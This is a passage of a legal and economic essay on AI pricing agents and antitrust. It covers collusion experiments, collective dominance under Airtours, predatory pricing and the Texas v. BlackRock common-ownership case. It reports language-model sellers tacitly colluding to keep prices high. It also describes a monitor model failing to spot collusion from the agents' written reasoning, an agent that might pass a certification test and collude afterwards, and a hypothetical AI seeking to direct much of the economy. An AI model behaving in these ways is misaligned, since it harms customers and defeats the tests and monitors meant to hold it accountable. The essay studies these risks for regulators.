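A real petrol station has neighbours with different costs, customers with loyalty cards and a supplier that changes its terms, and a new competitor may open down the road. The experiments leave out nearly all of this. Most have two to five sellers with identical costs, and no seller can enter or leave. The models are mostly small or cheap, partly because a single run of 1,000 rounds took Keppo and colleagues two or three days of computing. Lee expects the ranking of the four models to go out of date as companies replace them, and this seems likely to happen within months.

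Riemer and colleagues reply that simple markets probably understate the danger. Real firms meet the same competitors for years and face predictable seasons, both known to help people collude. That may be right, but real markets also have more sellers and more surprises, and the experiments can't show which effect is larger.

There is very little field evidence on pricing by language models. The best comparison comes from older pricing software. In a study of German petrol stations that Lee cites, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose in places with two stations after both had adopted the software, but not where only one had. This fits the experiments well, but the study doesn't show whether the two stations used the same program or had agreed to anything.

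### Four scenarios

Well before language models could set prices, the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke sorted these problems into four scenarios that lawyers still use.

In the messenger scenario, people agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the plan. This is an ordinary cartel, except that the software may change the evidence. In the hub-and-spoke scenario, competitors rely on one supplier's algorithm, as the casino hotels and the landlords who used RealPage allegedly did.

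In the predictable agent scenario, each firm separately adopts a program that monitors its rivals and reacts predictably. The managers may well know that prices will rise if every firm does this, but they make no agreement with each other. In the digital eye scenario, the programs learn on their own how to maximise profit, and prices end up high without any human having planned it or perhaps even noticed.

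Copies of the same model that act alike fall mainly under the "digital eye" scenario. They would move towards the "predictable agent" scenario if their owners had picked the model because their rivals used it. None of the scenarios quite fits central direction. It resembles a hub-and-spoke arrangement, except that the firms at the spokes may not know about one another.

### Whether existing law is enough

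Legal scholars disagree about whether new law is needed for pricing algorithms that learn to coordinate without an agreement. Sethi argued in 2026 that existing law is enough. The casino hotel ruling gives this view some support, because the judges found that the way the hotels used their shared software made an agreement plausible.

Riemer and colleagues disagree, arguing that courts look for intent and AI agents may leave no sign of it. They tested this by altering the internal activity of their DeepSeek agents during the pricing game. One adjustment made the agents behave almost perfectly competitively, with 1% of the monopoly gain, and the opposite adjustment raised that figure to 78%. Another model then read the agents' written reasoning and estimated how likely it was that they were colluding. Its estimate stayed between 32% and 34% throughout, and seven different models did no better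 as judges.

The experiment shows that written reasoning can differ from behaviour, but the agents were unusual because somebody had tampered with them. Ordinary agents can write openly about collusion. In Lee's markets, the notes of the Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek sellers used words such as "collude" or "collusion" in 21% to 34% of rounds. Those notes would be useful to a plaintiff, but they wouldn't prove an agreement, since tacit collusion is not one. Sethi's position is therefore strongest where humans knew what their rivals' software was doing, and weakest for copies whose owners knew nothing.

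Some lawyers would say nothing needs fixing, because people may lawfully watch their rivals and avoid price wars, and it seems odd to forbid a program to do the same. Riemer and colleagues call this comparison a mistake. They argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it difficult and it usually breaks down, and that AI agents remove that difficulty. This argument is good but incomplete. The law also tolerates tacit collusion because it is hard to know what a court should order.

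### Remedies and presumptions

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that courts lack a workable remedy for tacit collusion, which his father, Richard Posner, wanted to fight with antitrust law. A judge would find it much harder to tell two petrol stations to stop charging high prices than to tell a cartel's members to stop meeting, because the judge would have to decide what the right price was and revise it whenever the price of oil changed.

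This objection is somewhat weaker for software. A station owner can't help seeing the sign across the road, but a court could bar a pricing program from receiving competitors' prices, much as the RealPage settlement restricts what data the rent software may use. The results of Bichler and colleagues suggest that such an order would often lower prices. Deshpande and Jacobson found that prices returned to the competitive level when a few of the largest firms had to choose the most profitable output given what the others were currently producing. A regulator could in theory impose this rule on real firms, but would need detailed knowledge of their costs and customers to check that they obeyed it.

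The cheapest remedy would be to order firms to tell their AI not to collude, but it is also the least reliable. When GPT-5-mini was given this instruction, prices fell almost to cost. The small DeepSeek model instead raised its average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and made less money. The written ban tested by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had no reliable effect. Riemer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 responded to such instructions better than the small model did, so this remedy may work better as models improve.

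Jonathan Baker, a former chief economist of the Federal Trade Commission, proposes a presumption of agreement, under which the firms would have to disprove an agreement instead of the plaintiff having to prove one. This would help plaintiffs against owners who deliberately avoided learning what their software was doing.

Owners of copies could easily disprove an agreement, since they never made one. If a court accepted that defense, the presumption would achieve little against copies that act alike. If the court rejected it, the presumption would in effect ban charging high prices with the same software, and it would also catch firms whose programs simply tend to set prices at twice cost. Congress could pass such a ban, but it would do better to state it openly.

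### Testing the program

The economist Joseph Harrington suggested in 2018 that the law should focus on the pricing program itself. The law relies on evidence of meetings and messages because nobody can observe directly how a manager would respond to a price cut. With a program, an investigator can test a price cut and see the response. Riemer and colleagues describe two ways to apply Harrington's idea, which are interpreting the program, an approach they consider hopeless for language models, and running it in simulated markets.

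Tran and Yu's test comes close to what an investigator would need, and it detected programs they had built to punish price cuts. It has gaps, most of which they acknowledge. A program that punishes only large or repeated cuts could pass the test. The investigator needs a working copy of the program and a realistic model of its market. In some runs but not others, the same training method produced programs that punish, so testing one version of a program may reveal little about the next.

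A test for punishment would also miss some of the harm. The Gemini sellers whose prices froze at 3.00 in Lee's markets charged far more than a monopolist would. Once their prices had settled, Gemini sellers also rarely responded to a rival's price cut, so they might pass Harrington's test. Whether this is a flaw in the test depends on the law's purpose. If the law exists to stop firms from colluding, these sellers have done nothing wrong, but their customers would have paid less to a cartel charging the monopoly price.

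Riemer and colleagues would go further and require any reasoning agent to be certified before it makes decisions in a real market. The agent would have to show in trials that it sets sensible prices near the competitive level, so the sellers stuck at 3.00 would fail. Examiners would keep the test markets secret and change them often. They would test the agent against copies of itself, agents known to collude and agents known to compete, and would ignore its explanations of its own behavior. A firm that later changed the agent's instructions or retrained it would lose the certificate, just as modifying a product can void its safety approval.

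The proposal puts the burden on the firm that uses the agent, which seems fair, since an outsider can rarely find out how a rival's software works. But it has serious problems. An agent that detected the test could compete during the examination and collude afterwards, as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Riemer and colleagues raise this problem and suggest examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected the test, but nobody has shown that this method is reliable enough for a legal requirement. The examiners can calculate a competitive price only because they wrote the formula for demand, and in a real market nobody knows the formula. Bichler and colleagues also found that the same model may compete in one setting and keep prices high in another. A certificate would therefore have to cover a particular use, and a small business might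 need a new one every time it changed the information available to its agent.

### Requiring a variety of models

As a gentler policy, Keppo and colleagues suggest encouraging competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm. They base this on an experiment in which a language model competed against a Q-learning program. The pair never settled on a high price in 1,000 rounds, apparently because the program didn't respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices steady. They also suggest that merger reviewers should check whether a deal would give competing pricing systems the same goals, such as the same balance between current and future profit.

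The policy is attractive because nobody needs to prove how any program chose its prices. But firms choose between language models far more often than between a language model and a Q-learning program, and variety among language models has done little to lower prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the smaller model learned to follow the larger one, and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as with two copies of the larger model.

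An authority might try to apply the policy by calculating the Herfindahl-Hirschman index with models in place of firms. Four equal sellers that all ran Gemini would score 10,000, and two with Gemini and two with Claude would score 50² + 50² = 5,000. The mixed market is much less concentrated by that measure, but in Lee's experiment its sellers captured 92% of the monopoly gain, against 72% when all four used Gemini. With one seller for each of four models, the index falls to 2,500, and there prices did fall. An authority would still find it hard to justify, on the basis of 20 simulated runs, barring a petrol station from the good models because three nearby stations already use them.

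## Airtours and shared dominance: market power held by several firms together

The rules on market power, unlike the ban on agreements, could apply when different firms use copies of one model that set high prices without any contact between the firms. In Europe, several firms can hold market power together, while most American courts require that a single firm hold it.

### What American law requires for monopolization

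American courts take their definition of monopolization from *Grinnell*, a 1966 case about a company with 87% of the market for monitored fire and burglar alarms. A plaintiff must prove that a firm has monopoly power in a defined market and that it acquired or kept this power wilfully, not through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

Justice Scalia repeated this definition in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), known as *Trinko*. Verizon owned New York's local telephone network, and a rival's customer complained that Verizon had filled rivals' orders late or not at all. The justices held that the complaint did not amount to monopolization. Scalia added that a monopolist may lawfully charge monopoly prices, because the chance to charge them, at least for a while, encourages people to take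 risks and innovate. A monopolist breaks the law only if it also engages in anticompetitive conduct.

Courts usually infer monopoly power from market share. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a 90% share was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly not enough. *The Enigmas of Monopoly Power* (Hovenkamp, 2025) reviews the later cases. The Supreme Court accepted 81% in 1959, and a judge who ruled for Meta in 2025 noted that the Court had never found monopoly power in a party with less than 75%. Some lower courts have set the minimum at 65 or 70%. In *Competition And Monopoly*, a report it withdrew in 2009, the U.S. Department of Justice said it knew of no court that had found monopoly power in a firm with less than half the market.

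A high market share doesn't always bring power over prices. Suppose an AI directs seven of a town's ten equally sized petrol stations and raises their prices. If the other three have idle pumps, drivers will go there and the AI's stations will lose sales. As Hovenkamp explains, a firm can raise the market price by selling less only if its rivals can't make up the difference. A court would also have to count the seven stations as one firm before they could be said to have a 70% share.

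### Why American courts reject "shared monopoly"

Customers have sometimes asked American courts to add up the market shares of separate firms. In *Oxbow Carbon & Minerals LLC v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2013), coal and petroleum coke companies sued the two railroads that dominated freight in the western United States. They alleged that the railroads had imposed the same fuel surcharge and stopped competing for each other's existing customers. Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia joined the "vast majority" of courts in holding that a shared monopoly cannot violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act. In his view, Congress was worried about one company dominating a whole market. He found the phrase "shared monopoly" paradoxical because a market with a few large sellers is an oligopoly.

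There are a few exceptions. In 1946 the Supreme Court combined the market shares of three tobacco companies, which totaled more than 68%, but those companies had been convicted of conspiracy. More recently, a court let US Airways pursue a monopolization claim against a firm with about half the market, based on direct evidence such as high prices and excessive profits. The defendant objected that this reasoning would make three firms in the same market all monopolists, but the court saw no rule against that. Hovenkamp thinks this was a mistake, because monopoly power includes the power to exclude competitors, and if two "monopolists" share a market, neither has excluded the other.

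Hovenkamp is probably right about what the word means, but his reading leaves tacit collusion outside both sections of the Act. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.*, a 1993 case about cigarettes, the U.S. Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process by which firms "might in effect share monopoly power", and called it "not in itself unlawful". So if the town's ten petrol stations had separate owners but were all run by copies of one model, and the copies settled on the monopoly price, American law would offer drivers very little help, because no station would be a monopolist and the owners would have made no agreement.

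### Collective dominance in Europe

Article 102 prohibits abuse of a dominant position by "one or more undertakings", and European judges have gradually clarified when several firms hold such a position together. In the *Italian Flat Glass* case of 1992, the Commission had accused three Italian glassmakers of running a cartel and of abusing a dominant position they held together. The Court of First Instance, then the lower of the two main European courts, accepted that independent firms could be dominant together if economic links united them. But it would not let the Commission prove this by reusing the facts of the alleged cartel.

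These links can go beyond contracts, licences and similar agreements. In *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, a 2000 case about shipping lines between northern Europe and what was then Zaire, the European Court of Justice considered whether the firms acted on the market as a collective entity. The shipping lines had a formal agreement, but the court said that such an agreement was not essential, and that the structure of the market might itself connect firms closely enough.

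The Court of First Instance gave the fullest explanation in a merger case, *Airtours plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2002). Airtours, a British seller of package holidays, wanted to buy its competitor First Choice. By the Commission's figures, Thomson had 27% of the British market for short-haul package holidays, Airtours 21%, Thomas Cook 20% and First Choice 11%. The merger would have left three large companies with almost 80%. The Commission blocked it in 1999, predicting that the three would each offer fewer holidays so that prices would rise. It did not claim that they would agree to do this.

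Airtours argued that the market should include long-haul holidays, which would have changed each firm's market share. The judges kept the narrower short-haul market, partly because of the difference in price. In the summer of 1998, a week's short-haul package cost £369 on average and a long-haul one £781, so few customers would have treated them as substitutes.

However, Airtours won on collective dominance. The judges accepted that mutual dependence in a market with few sellers, like that of the two petrol stations facing each other across a road, can be an economic link. But they required proof of three conditions, which *Package deal*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, calls transparency, deterrence and external stability. Agence Europe's *Court annuls Commission decision to refuse to authorise Airtours/First Choice merger* (2002) reports that the package holiday market met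 none of them.

### Would copies meet the Airtours conditions?

Transparency means that each firm can find out, quickly and precisely enough, whether the others are keeping to the common policy. It is not enough for a firm to know that everyone would profit from high prices. Tour operators plan their holidays long before the season begins, through many separate decisions about flights and hotels, and the judges doubted that an operator could tell in time whether a rival was limiting the number of holidays it offered.

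Copies that price petrol would have no difficulty seeing each other's prices, which are posted on signs, but copies that quote private rates to freight customers would find it harder. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were lower when one agent couldn't see the other's past prices.

Copies of the same model might also match each other's prices without seeing them, as Lee's Gemini sellers did when they all opened at the same price. A lawyer could argue that a copy knows what its rival will do because it would do the same itself. But the Court of First Instance required each firm to have a means of knowing whether the others were maintaining the common policy, and it is not clear that even a good prediction would qualify. The argument would also be hard to make for a copy that doesn't know its rival uses the same model.

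The deterrence condition fits copies worst. The judges reasoned that firms keep prices high over time only if each expects retaliation for a price cut. The tour operators could not easily retaliate, because they would have struggled to put more good holidays on sale once the season had begun. Software can retaliate within minutes, but it may not always do so. Some of the models that Tran and Yu trained kept prices high without punishing anyone. Copies like these would keep prices high for as long as nobody changed the software, but on a strict reading they would still fail the test.

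The Airtours conditions may not have to be applied strictly. In 2008, in a case about the merger of Sony's and Bertelsmann's record businesses, the European Court of Justice warned against checking them mechanically and in isolation, without considering how the supposed coordination would work as a whole. Deterrence matters because it helps show whether high prices will last. If the Commission could show that a program never undercuts rivals, it would have answered that question without evidence of deterrence.

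American judges treat retaliation differently. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group* that it would be illogical to condemn a firm for cutting its price to a competitive level to discipline a maverick, because customers gain while the cut lasts. So if one copy punished another by matching its price, this would help prove collective dominance in Europe but would be an ordinary lawful price cut in the United States.

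External stability means that competitors and customers outside the group can't spoil the arrangement. Several hundred small tour operators, none with more than 5% of sales, competed with the four big ones, and the judges thought the small ones could offer more holidays if the big ones offered fewer. When sellers use copies of the same AI model, external stability depends on how many of them do. If three petrol stations out of ten run copies and charge too much, drivers can go to the other seven. If nine do, the tenth may not have enough pumps to serve the drivers who want to switch.

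New competitors are usually the best hope in such a market, but a new station might well rent the same popular model as the others, and its copy might charge the same high price from the start. A station with a different model would not necessarily help either, since mixing models did not reliably lower prices in Lee's markets.

### Why Europe rarely uses the doctrine

If all three conditions were met, the copies' owners would be collectively dominant, which is lawful, so the Commission would still have to prove an abuse. Copies that charge high prices don't shut anyone out, and if anything they make room for cheaper rivals. The Commission would therefore have to show that the prices themselves were unfair. Article 102 does prohibit unfair prices, but a judge would again have to decide what the right price is.

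Partly for such reasons, collective dominance has mattered much more in merger review than in cases about past conduct. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), published in September, deal only with conduct that excludes competitors. *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, by the law firm White & Case, reports that they contain an expanded chapter on collective dominance, including tacit collusion, but acknowledge that authorities have rarely enforced Article 102 on this basis. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* notes that the guidelines bind only the Commission, though national authorities and courts may follow them.

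Marinova (2025), in *Collective Dominance Under Scrutiny*, criticised the draft of these guidelines for borrowing a framework from merger control without explaining what evidence would prove past collective dominance. Merger reviewers predict whether firms will coordinate, whereas the task in an Article 102 case is to explain prices the firms have already set. Marinova suggests that parallel conduct can sometimes be evidence in itself, when it would make no sense for firms without joint market power.

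That rule would be useful for human managers, who generally have reasons for their prices, but riskier for language models. Lee's four GPT sellers set prices that made no commercial sense, yet they had no joint power that could explain them. An authority applying Marinova's test to software would first have to rule out that the software was simply pricing badly.

### When low prices break the law

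An AI whose goal is to direct as much of the economy as possible may set low prices, rather than the high prices discussed so far. This is the hardest case for the rules on market power, because competition law exists largely to encourage low prices.

The exception is predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out or discipline its rivals and then charges more. The American test comes from *Brooke Group*. The cigarette maker Liggett had introduced cheap generics, and its competitor Brown & Williamson responded with its own, giving wholesalers large rebates on them. Liggett alleged that Brown & Williamson was using the rebates to sell below cost and make Liggett raise its prices.

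The U.S. Supreme Court held that a plaintiff in such a case must prove that the seller's price was below an appropriate measure of its costs. The justices have never settled which measure to use, but the parties here agreed on average variable cost, meaning the costs that change with output, divided by the number of units produced. The plaintiff must also prove that the seller had a realistic prospect of recoupment, which means earning back its losses, with interest, through higher prices later. The justices reasoned that without recoupment, customers simply benefit from the lower prices.

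Liggett lost because it could not show that recoupment was likely. Brown & Williamson had only 11 or 12% of the cigarette market, so the industry would have to make about $9 in extra profit from later price rises for the company to recover each $1 it had spent. The other $8 would go to competitors that had risked nothing.

This calculation would change if one AI directed most of the companies in the market, because it could let one of them take the loss and collect the later profits through the others. The justices also thought predation by several firms was especially unlikely because the firms would have to divide the losses and gains and resist cheating one another. One AI would have neither problem, so a judge who looked only at the company that cut its price would underestimate the chance of recoupment.

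The European test goes back to a 1991 case against the Dutch chemicals group Akzo. If a dominant firm's price is below its average variable cost, the Commission may presume an abuse. If the price is above that but below average total cost, which also includes fixed costs such as rent, it is an abuse only if the firm is carrying out a plan to eliminate a competitor. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the firm could recoup its losses, which makes the European test stricter than the American one. But the test applies only to dominant firms, and under the new guidelines dominance is generally unlikely below a 40% market share.

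### How a patient seller can grow within the rules

Suppose a town buys 10 million litres of petrol a year from ten equal stations, all charging €1.70 a litre. Each station pays €1.50 a litre for its petrol, and rent, wages and other fixed costs add 10 cents, so its average total cost is €1.60. Each station sells a million litres and makes a profit of €100,000 a year.

An AI that runs one of the stations cuts its price to €1.64 a litre. The other owners depend on their ten-cent margin for their income and keep their prices the same. Drivers change their habits slowly, so the AI gains five percentage points of the market each year. It adds pumps and sites as it grows, which keeps its cost at €1.60 a litre.

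| Year | AI's market share | Profit at €1.64 | Profit if it had stayed at €1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | €60,000 | €100,000 |
| 2 | 20% | €80,000 | €100,000 |
| 3 | 25% | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| 4 | 30% | €120,000 | €100,000 |
| 5 | 35% | €140,000 | €100,000 |
| Total | | €500,000 | €500,000 |

After five years the AI has earned exactly as much as it would have by doing nothing, and it has 35% of the town's petrol sales instead of 10%. An owner who needed the money sooner would not have tried this. The AI never sold below either measure of cost, so a claim under the American test fails at the first step, before recoupment is considered. In Europe the AI wasn't even dominant. Its share would pass 40% in the sixth year, but its price would still be four cents above average total cost.

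The other stations could have stopped this by matching the price. Drivers would then have paid €1.64 everywhere, which is what competition is supposed to achieve. That is a strong argument for the rule. As the justices explained in *Brooke Group*, if competitors could sue over price cuts like this one, firms would be afraid to make them, and antitrust suits would become a way to keep prices high.

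An AI-run company may also have lower costs than its competitors, since it needs no managers. If it saved five cents a litre this way, it could charge €1.58 and still make three cents, while any station that matched it would lose two. American courts allow this too, because they compare a price with the seller's own costs. The U.S. Supreme Court has refused to treat prices below competitors' costs as a harm to competition. European authorities also normally start from the dominant firm's own costs.

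At €1.64, the AI would reach a 70% market share in the twelfth year, enough for monopoly power in many American courts. But it would have gained that share by selling cheaper petrol, which *Grinnell* protects, so a plaintiff would have no anticompetitive conduct to point to. Nachbar (2026) explains in *Causation and Power in Antitrust Enforcement* that the antitrust laws prohibit only conduct that harms competition, so whoever sues must connect the harm to the conduct.

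The AI could then raise its price to €1.80. Under *Trinko* this would be lawful, on the theory that high prices attract new competitors. But anyone considering building a new station would know that the AI could cut its price back to €1.64 the day the station opened, still without selling at a loss, and might decide not to build it.

The European Court of Justice dealt with something similar in *Compagnie Maritime Belge*. The shipping lines in that case had more than 90% of the traffic on their routes. When an independent competitor appeared, they scheduled "fighting ships" around its sailing dates, matched its rates and shared the lost revenue. The court upheld the finding of abuse without requiring proof that the rates were below cost. But it tied its ruling closely to the facts, and the ruling probably wouldn't cover an AI that cut its price for every driver in town.

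The economist Aaron Edlin proposed a broader rule for the United States in 2002. If a newcomer entered a monopolist's market with a much lower price, the monopolist could not cut its own price deeply until the newcomer had had time to establish itself, perhaps a year or more. The AI would then have a reason to keep its price low even before anyone entered. But drivers who stayed with the AI's stations would keep paying €1.80 while the restriction lasted. The rule would also apply only to monopolists, so it would not restrict an AI with a small share of each of many markets.

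## Texas v. BlackRock: the same owners and directors across competitors

Large fund managers are the closest existing example of one decision-maker with influence over many rival firms. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street invest other people's money, much of it in funds that buy shares in every company in a stock index. Each is therefore among the largest shareholders of several airlines, several banks and several coal producers at once. They don't run these companies, but they vote on who sits on the boards. In 2024, a group of American states sued the three, accusing them of using their shares to make coal scarce.

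### Why a manager might compete less

A company's manager is supposed to serve its shareholders. Shareholders who own nothing else in the industry want the company to take customers from its rivals. But if they also own the rivals, as the Standard Oil shareholders did after 1911, part of their gain on one holding is a loss on another. According to the common ownership theory, managers therefore compete less.

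Suppose two haulage companies, A and B, each carry half the freight on a route. A's manager is considering a price cut that would raise A's yearly profit by €6 million and lower B's by €10 million. Three funds each own 10% of both companies. Each fund would gain €0.6 million on its shares in A and lose €1 million on its shares in B, so all three would prefer A not to cut its prices. The other 70% of A belongs to thousands of small shareholders, and those who own no shares in B would want the cut.

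The outcome depends on whose wishes count. Economists often assume that a shareholder's influence is proportional to its stake, and that the manager maximises A's profit plus w times B's profit, where

w = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (a₁² + a₂² + …)

a₁ is the first shareholder's fraction of A, b₁ is the same shareholder's fraction of B, and so on. The three funds add 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03 to both the top and the bottom. The small shareholders' stakes are so tiny that their squares add almost nothing. So w is about 1, and the manager cares as much about B's profit as about A's. The price cut is worth 6 − 10 = −€4 million, so the manager drops it.

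Now suppose a founder holds 30% of A and nothing in B. The bottom of the fraction rises to 0.03 + 0.3² = 0.12, and w falls to 0.25. The cut is worth 6 − 0.25 × 10 = €3.5 million, so it goes ahead.

Economists use the same weights to modify the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A market split equally between two companies scores 5,000 on the standard index. The modified version adds 2 × 50 × 50 × w, where w is the weight. The total is 10,000, the score of a monopoly, when w is 1 for both companies, and 6,250 when w is 0.25. The modified index can therefore treat two companies as something between one firm and two. It would not help with the hundred AI-run companies, though, because an AI that owns no shares doesn't change w.

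The example also shows a weak point in the theory. The two companies behave like a monopoly because the example assumes that the owners of 70% of the shares have practically no influence. The theory also has to explain how the funds' wishes reach the person who sets prices. They may do so through executive pay. Miguel Antón and colleagues found in 2023 that managers' pay depends less on their own company's performance where common owners hold more of the industry. A manager with such a contract has less reason to compete for customers, even if no fund ever mentions prices.

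### The airline study and its critics

The best-known evidence comes from American airlines. In a 2018 study, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu calculated the modified index for individual routes in each quarter from 2001 to 2014 and examined whether fares on a route rose when its airlines came to have more owners in common. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than if the airlines had had separate owners.

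Fares and shareholdings might move together for some other reason, so the economists also looked at BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors in 2009. The deal combined two large sets of airline shares, and BlackRock is unlikely to have made it because of air fares. Fares rose more on the routes where the deal increased common ownership most.

Critics focused on the index, which combines data on ownership and market shares. If an airline leaves a route, the index changes because the remaining airlines' market shares do, and fares probably rise, even if no shareholder has bought or sold anything. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reported in 2022 that the correlation between the index and fares came from the market shares, not the ownership data. Pauline Kennedy and colleagues had already found no evidence of higher fares when they measured managers' incentives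 differently. The Barclays test avoided part of this problem by using market shares from before the deal. But the routes it singled out may have differed in other ways, at a time when airlines were merging and recovering from a recession.

Further research hasn't settled the argument. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson tested whether American cereal makers set prices as if they cared about their rivals' profits, and found that the data fitted better with each company pursuing only its own profit. In later work, Azar and Xavier Vives found that common ownership by the three big fund managers was associated with lower air fares, while common ownership by other investors was associated with higher ones. They attribute this to the big three owning shares across the whole economy, including in companies that buy plane tickets. An AI that directed companies in a hundred markets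 might have a similar reason to keep some prices down, since many of its companies would be customers of the others.

Economists still disagreed in 2025 and 2026 about whether common ownership reduces competition. The theory is coherent, and the airline results are hard to dismiss entirely, but they are too fragile to support a rule against owning shares in competitors. The states suing over coal did not need such a rule, because they accused the fund managers of using their shares to press coal companies to cut output.

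### Nine coal companies

Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, and two more states had joined by January 2025. The states allege that the three managers held shares in nine publicly traded coal producers, including Peabody Energy and Arch Resources, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. The managers' alleged combined stakes ranged from 24.94% to 34.19% in seven of the producers and were 10.85% and 8.30% in the other two. The states also allege that BlackRock was the largest or second-largest shareholder in all nine.

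The states alleged that the managers used these shares to reduce the supply of coal. All three joined the Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative in 2021 and committed to a voting policy consistent with net zero emissions by 2050. BlackRock and State Street also joined a second climate group, Climate Action 100+, and voted against directors of coal companies whose climate disclosures they considered inadequate. Vanguard met with the management of at least four of the companies. The states argued that a coal company can realistically cut its emissions only by mining less coal.

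The states supported this with figures for 2019 to 2022. The price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose by 25.5%, while its producers cut their output by 19.2%. In the South Powder River Basin, a mining region that the states treated as a separate market, the price rose by 21.2%. The publicly traded companies' output there fell by 18.2%, while privately held companies increased theirs by 6.1%.

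The comparison with private companies is the most interesting because both groups faced the same prices, but only one had these shareholders. However, the trend in output depends heavily on the starting year. Output fell sharply in 2020, partly because of the pandemic, so it rose if measured from that year. S&P Global (2025) concluded that broader economic and logistical forces appeared to have held back American coal production.

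The states alleged that each manager had violated Section 7 of the Clayton Act by the way it acquired and used its shares. They also alleged that the three managers had violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing with one another to press for lower output and to make the coal companies publish information that would let each company work out the others' future production.

### What the judge decided

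In May 2025, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement of interest supporting the states. The judge relied on passages about ordinary points of merger law, although the Texas Attorney General's Office had announced the statement as help against a "green energy" ideology. The agencies argued that a stake need only be big enough to influence a company's decisions in an anticompetitive way, and that the harm need not come from any one purchase of shares. They added that fund managers may still discuss good governance with the companies they invest in, and that the problem arises when shareholders discourage those companies from competing with each other.

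Judge Jeremy Kernodle let nearly all of the case go ahead on 1 August 2025, dismissing only three claims under state consumer protection laws. He had to assume that the allegations were true, as the court did in the Atlantic City hotel case.

The judge held that a shareholder can violate Section 7 of the Clayton Act without controlling the company. He relied on a 1957 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court found that the chemicals company du Pont had violated Section 7 with a 23% stake in General Motors. The three managers' combined stakes exceeded 23% in seven of the nine coal companies. But du Pont was a single shareholder, so adding up the three managers' stakes makes sense only if they acted together, which the states still have to prove.

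Kernodle called the alleged agreement "a close call". He found no direct evidence of a conspiracy, because joining a climate group is a promise to the public and not necessarily to the other members. But BlackRock and Vanguard joined the net zero group on the same day, and State Street followed within weeks. The managers shared a moral motive and a financial one, and each had a better chance of changing the companies' behaviour if the others joined in. He thought this was enough to make an agreement plausible.

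The judge refused to treat the alleged agreement as unlawful per se. That rule would cover coal companies that agreed to mine less coal, but investors who agree to pressure coal companies compete in a different industry, and courts had no experience of such a case. The states will therefore have to prove real harm under the rule of reason. This makes such a scheme harder to condemn than a cartel of coal companies, although coal buyers might be just as badly off.

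### Shares held "solely for investment"

The managers' main defence to the Clayton Act claim was the exemption for passive investors. It has two conditions. The investor must have bought the shares "solely for investment", and must not be using them "by voting or otherwise" to lessen competition substantially, or to try to. (Similar words appear in the separate rules on which share purchases the authorities must hear about in advance.)

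An investor can therefore lose the exemption long after buying the shares. Under the du Pont judgment, the government may sue whenever someone starts using the shares to harm competition, even if the purchase was innocent. An unsuccessful attempt to harm competition also ends the exemption.

The managers argued that a small shareholder "uses" its shares only by doing something drastic, such as demanding seats on the board or threatening a takeover. Kernodle disagreed. He read the words "or otherwise" to cover any use, so voting against a director or meeting privately with management can count if the purpose or effect is to reduce competition.

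This worried the fund industry. *State of Texas, et al. v. BlackRock, et. al* (2025), from the trade association SIFMA, describes the issue in its brief as whether passive investors could break the law simply by owning shares in competing companies. Kernodle replied that the states were attacking what the managers did with their shares, not merely that they held them. As far as he knew, no court had decided whether overlapping shareholdings could violate Section 7, but he saw nothing in the text to rule it out.

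If an AI had one of its companies buy 10% stakes in several rival hauliers, this reading would restrict it quite strictly, because the company would lose the exemption as soon as it voted those shares to keep freight prices up. Section 7 would still not cover an AI that runs companies without acquiring shares or assets, even though such an AI has far more influence over them than BlackRock has over Peabody.

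### The settlement and what is left of the case

In its answer to the complaint, BlackRock blamed the decline in coal production on falling demand from power stations, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The managers' lawyers had earlier told the court there was no evidence that the firms had coordinated their decisions or told any producer to cut output, as Claims Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026) reports.

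Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied any wrongdoing. The *Stipulated Order of Dismissal of Vanguard with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, 2026) permanently ended the case against the company. State Street called the lawsuit baseless and said the settlement did not change that.

Besides the payment, Vanguard made "Passivity Commitments" that last five years, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. It must vote its American funds' shares solely to earn those funds' investors the best long-term returns. It may not urge a company to reduce its carbon emissions, and it may not belong to an organisation that pushes for specific emissions or output targets. It also promised not to direct companies' business strategies, nominate directors or pressure companies by threatening to sell its shares, according to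 the Nebraska Attorney General's Office.

These terms address the climate activism that the states objected to. They do much less about the problem economists had worried about, which is that a fund that owns shares in all the coal producers could earn the best long-term returns if none of them competed very hard. A coal company's manager might understand this without hearing from Vanguard.

BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. In March 2026 they asked Kernodle to dismiss the claims based on what people paid for electricity, arguing that too many other markets and companies lie between a shareholder vote at a coal producer and a household's bill. The states opposed the request in April, and the two managers repeated their argument in May.

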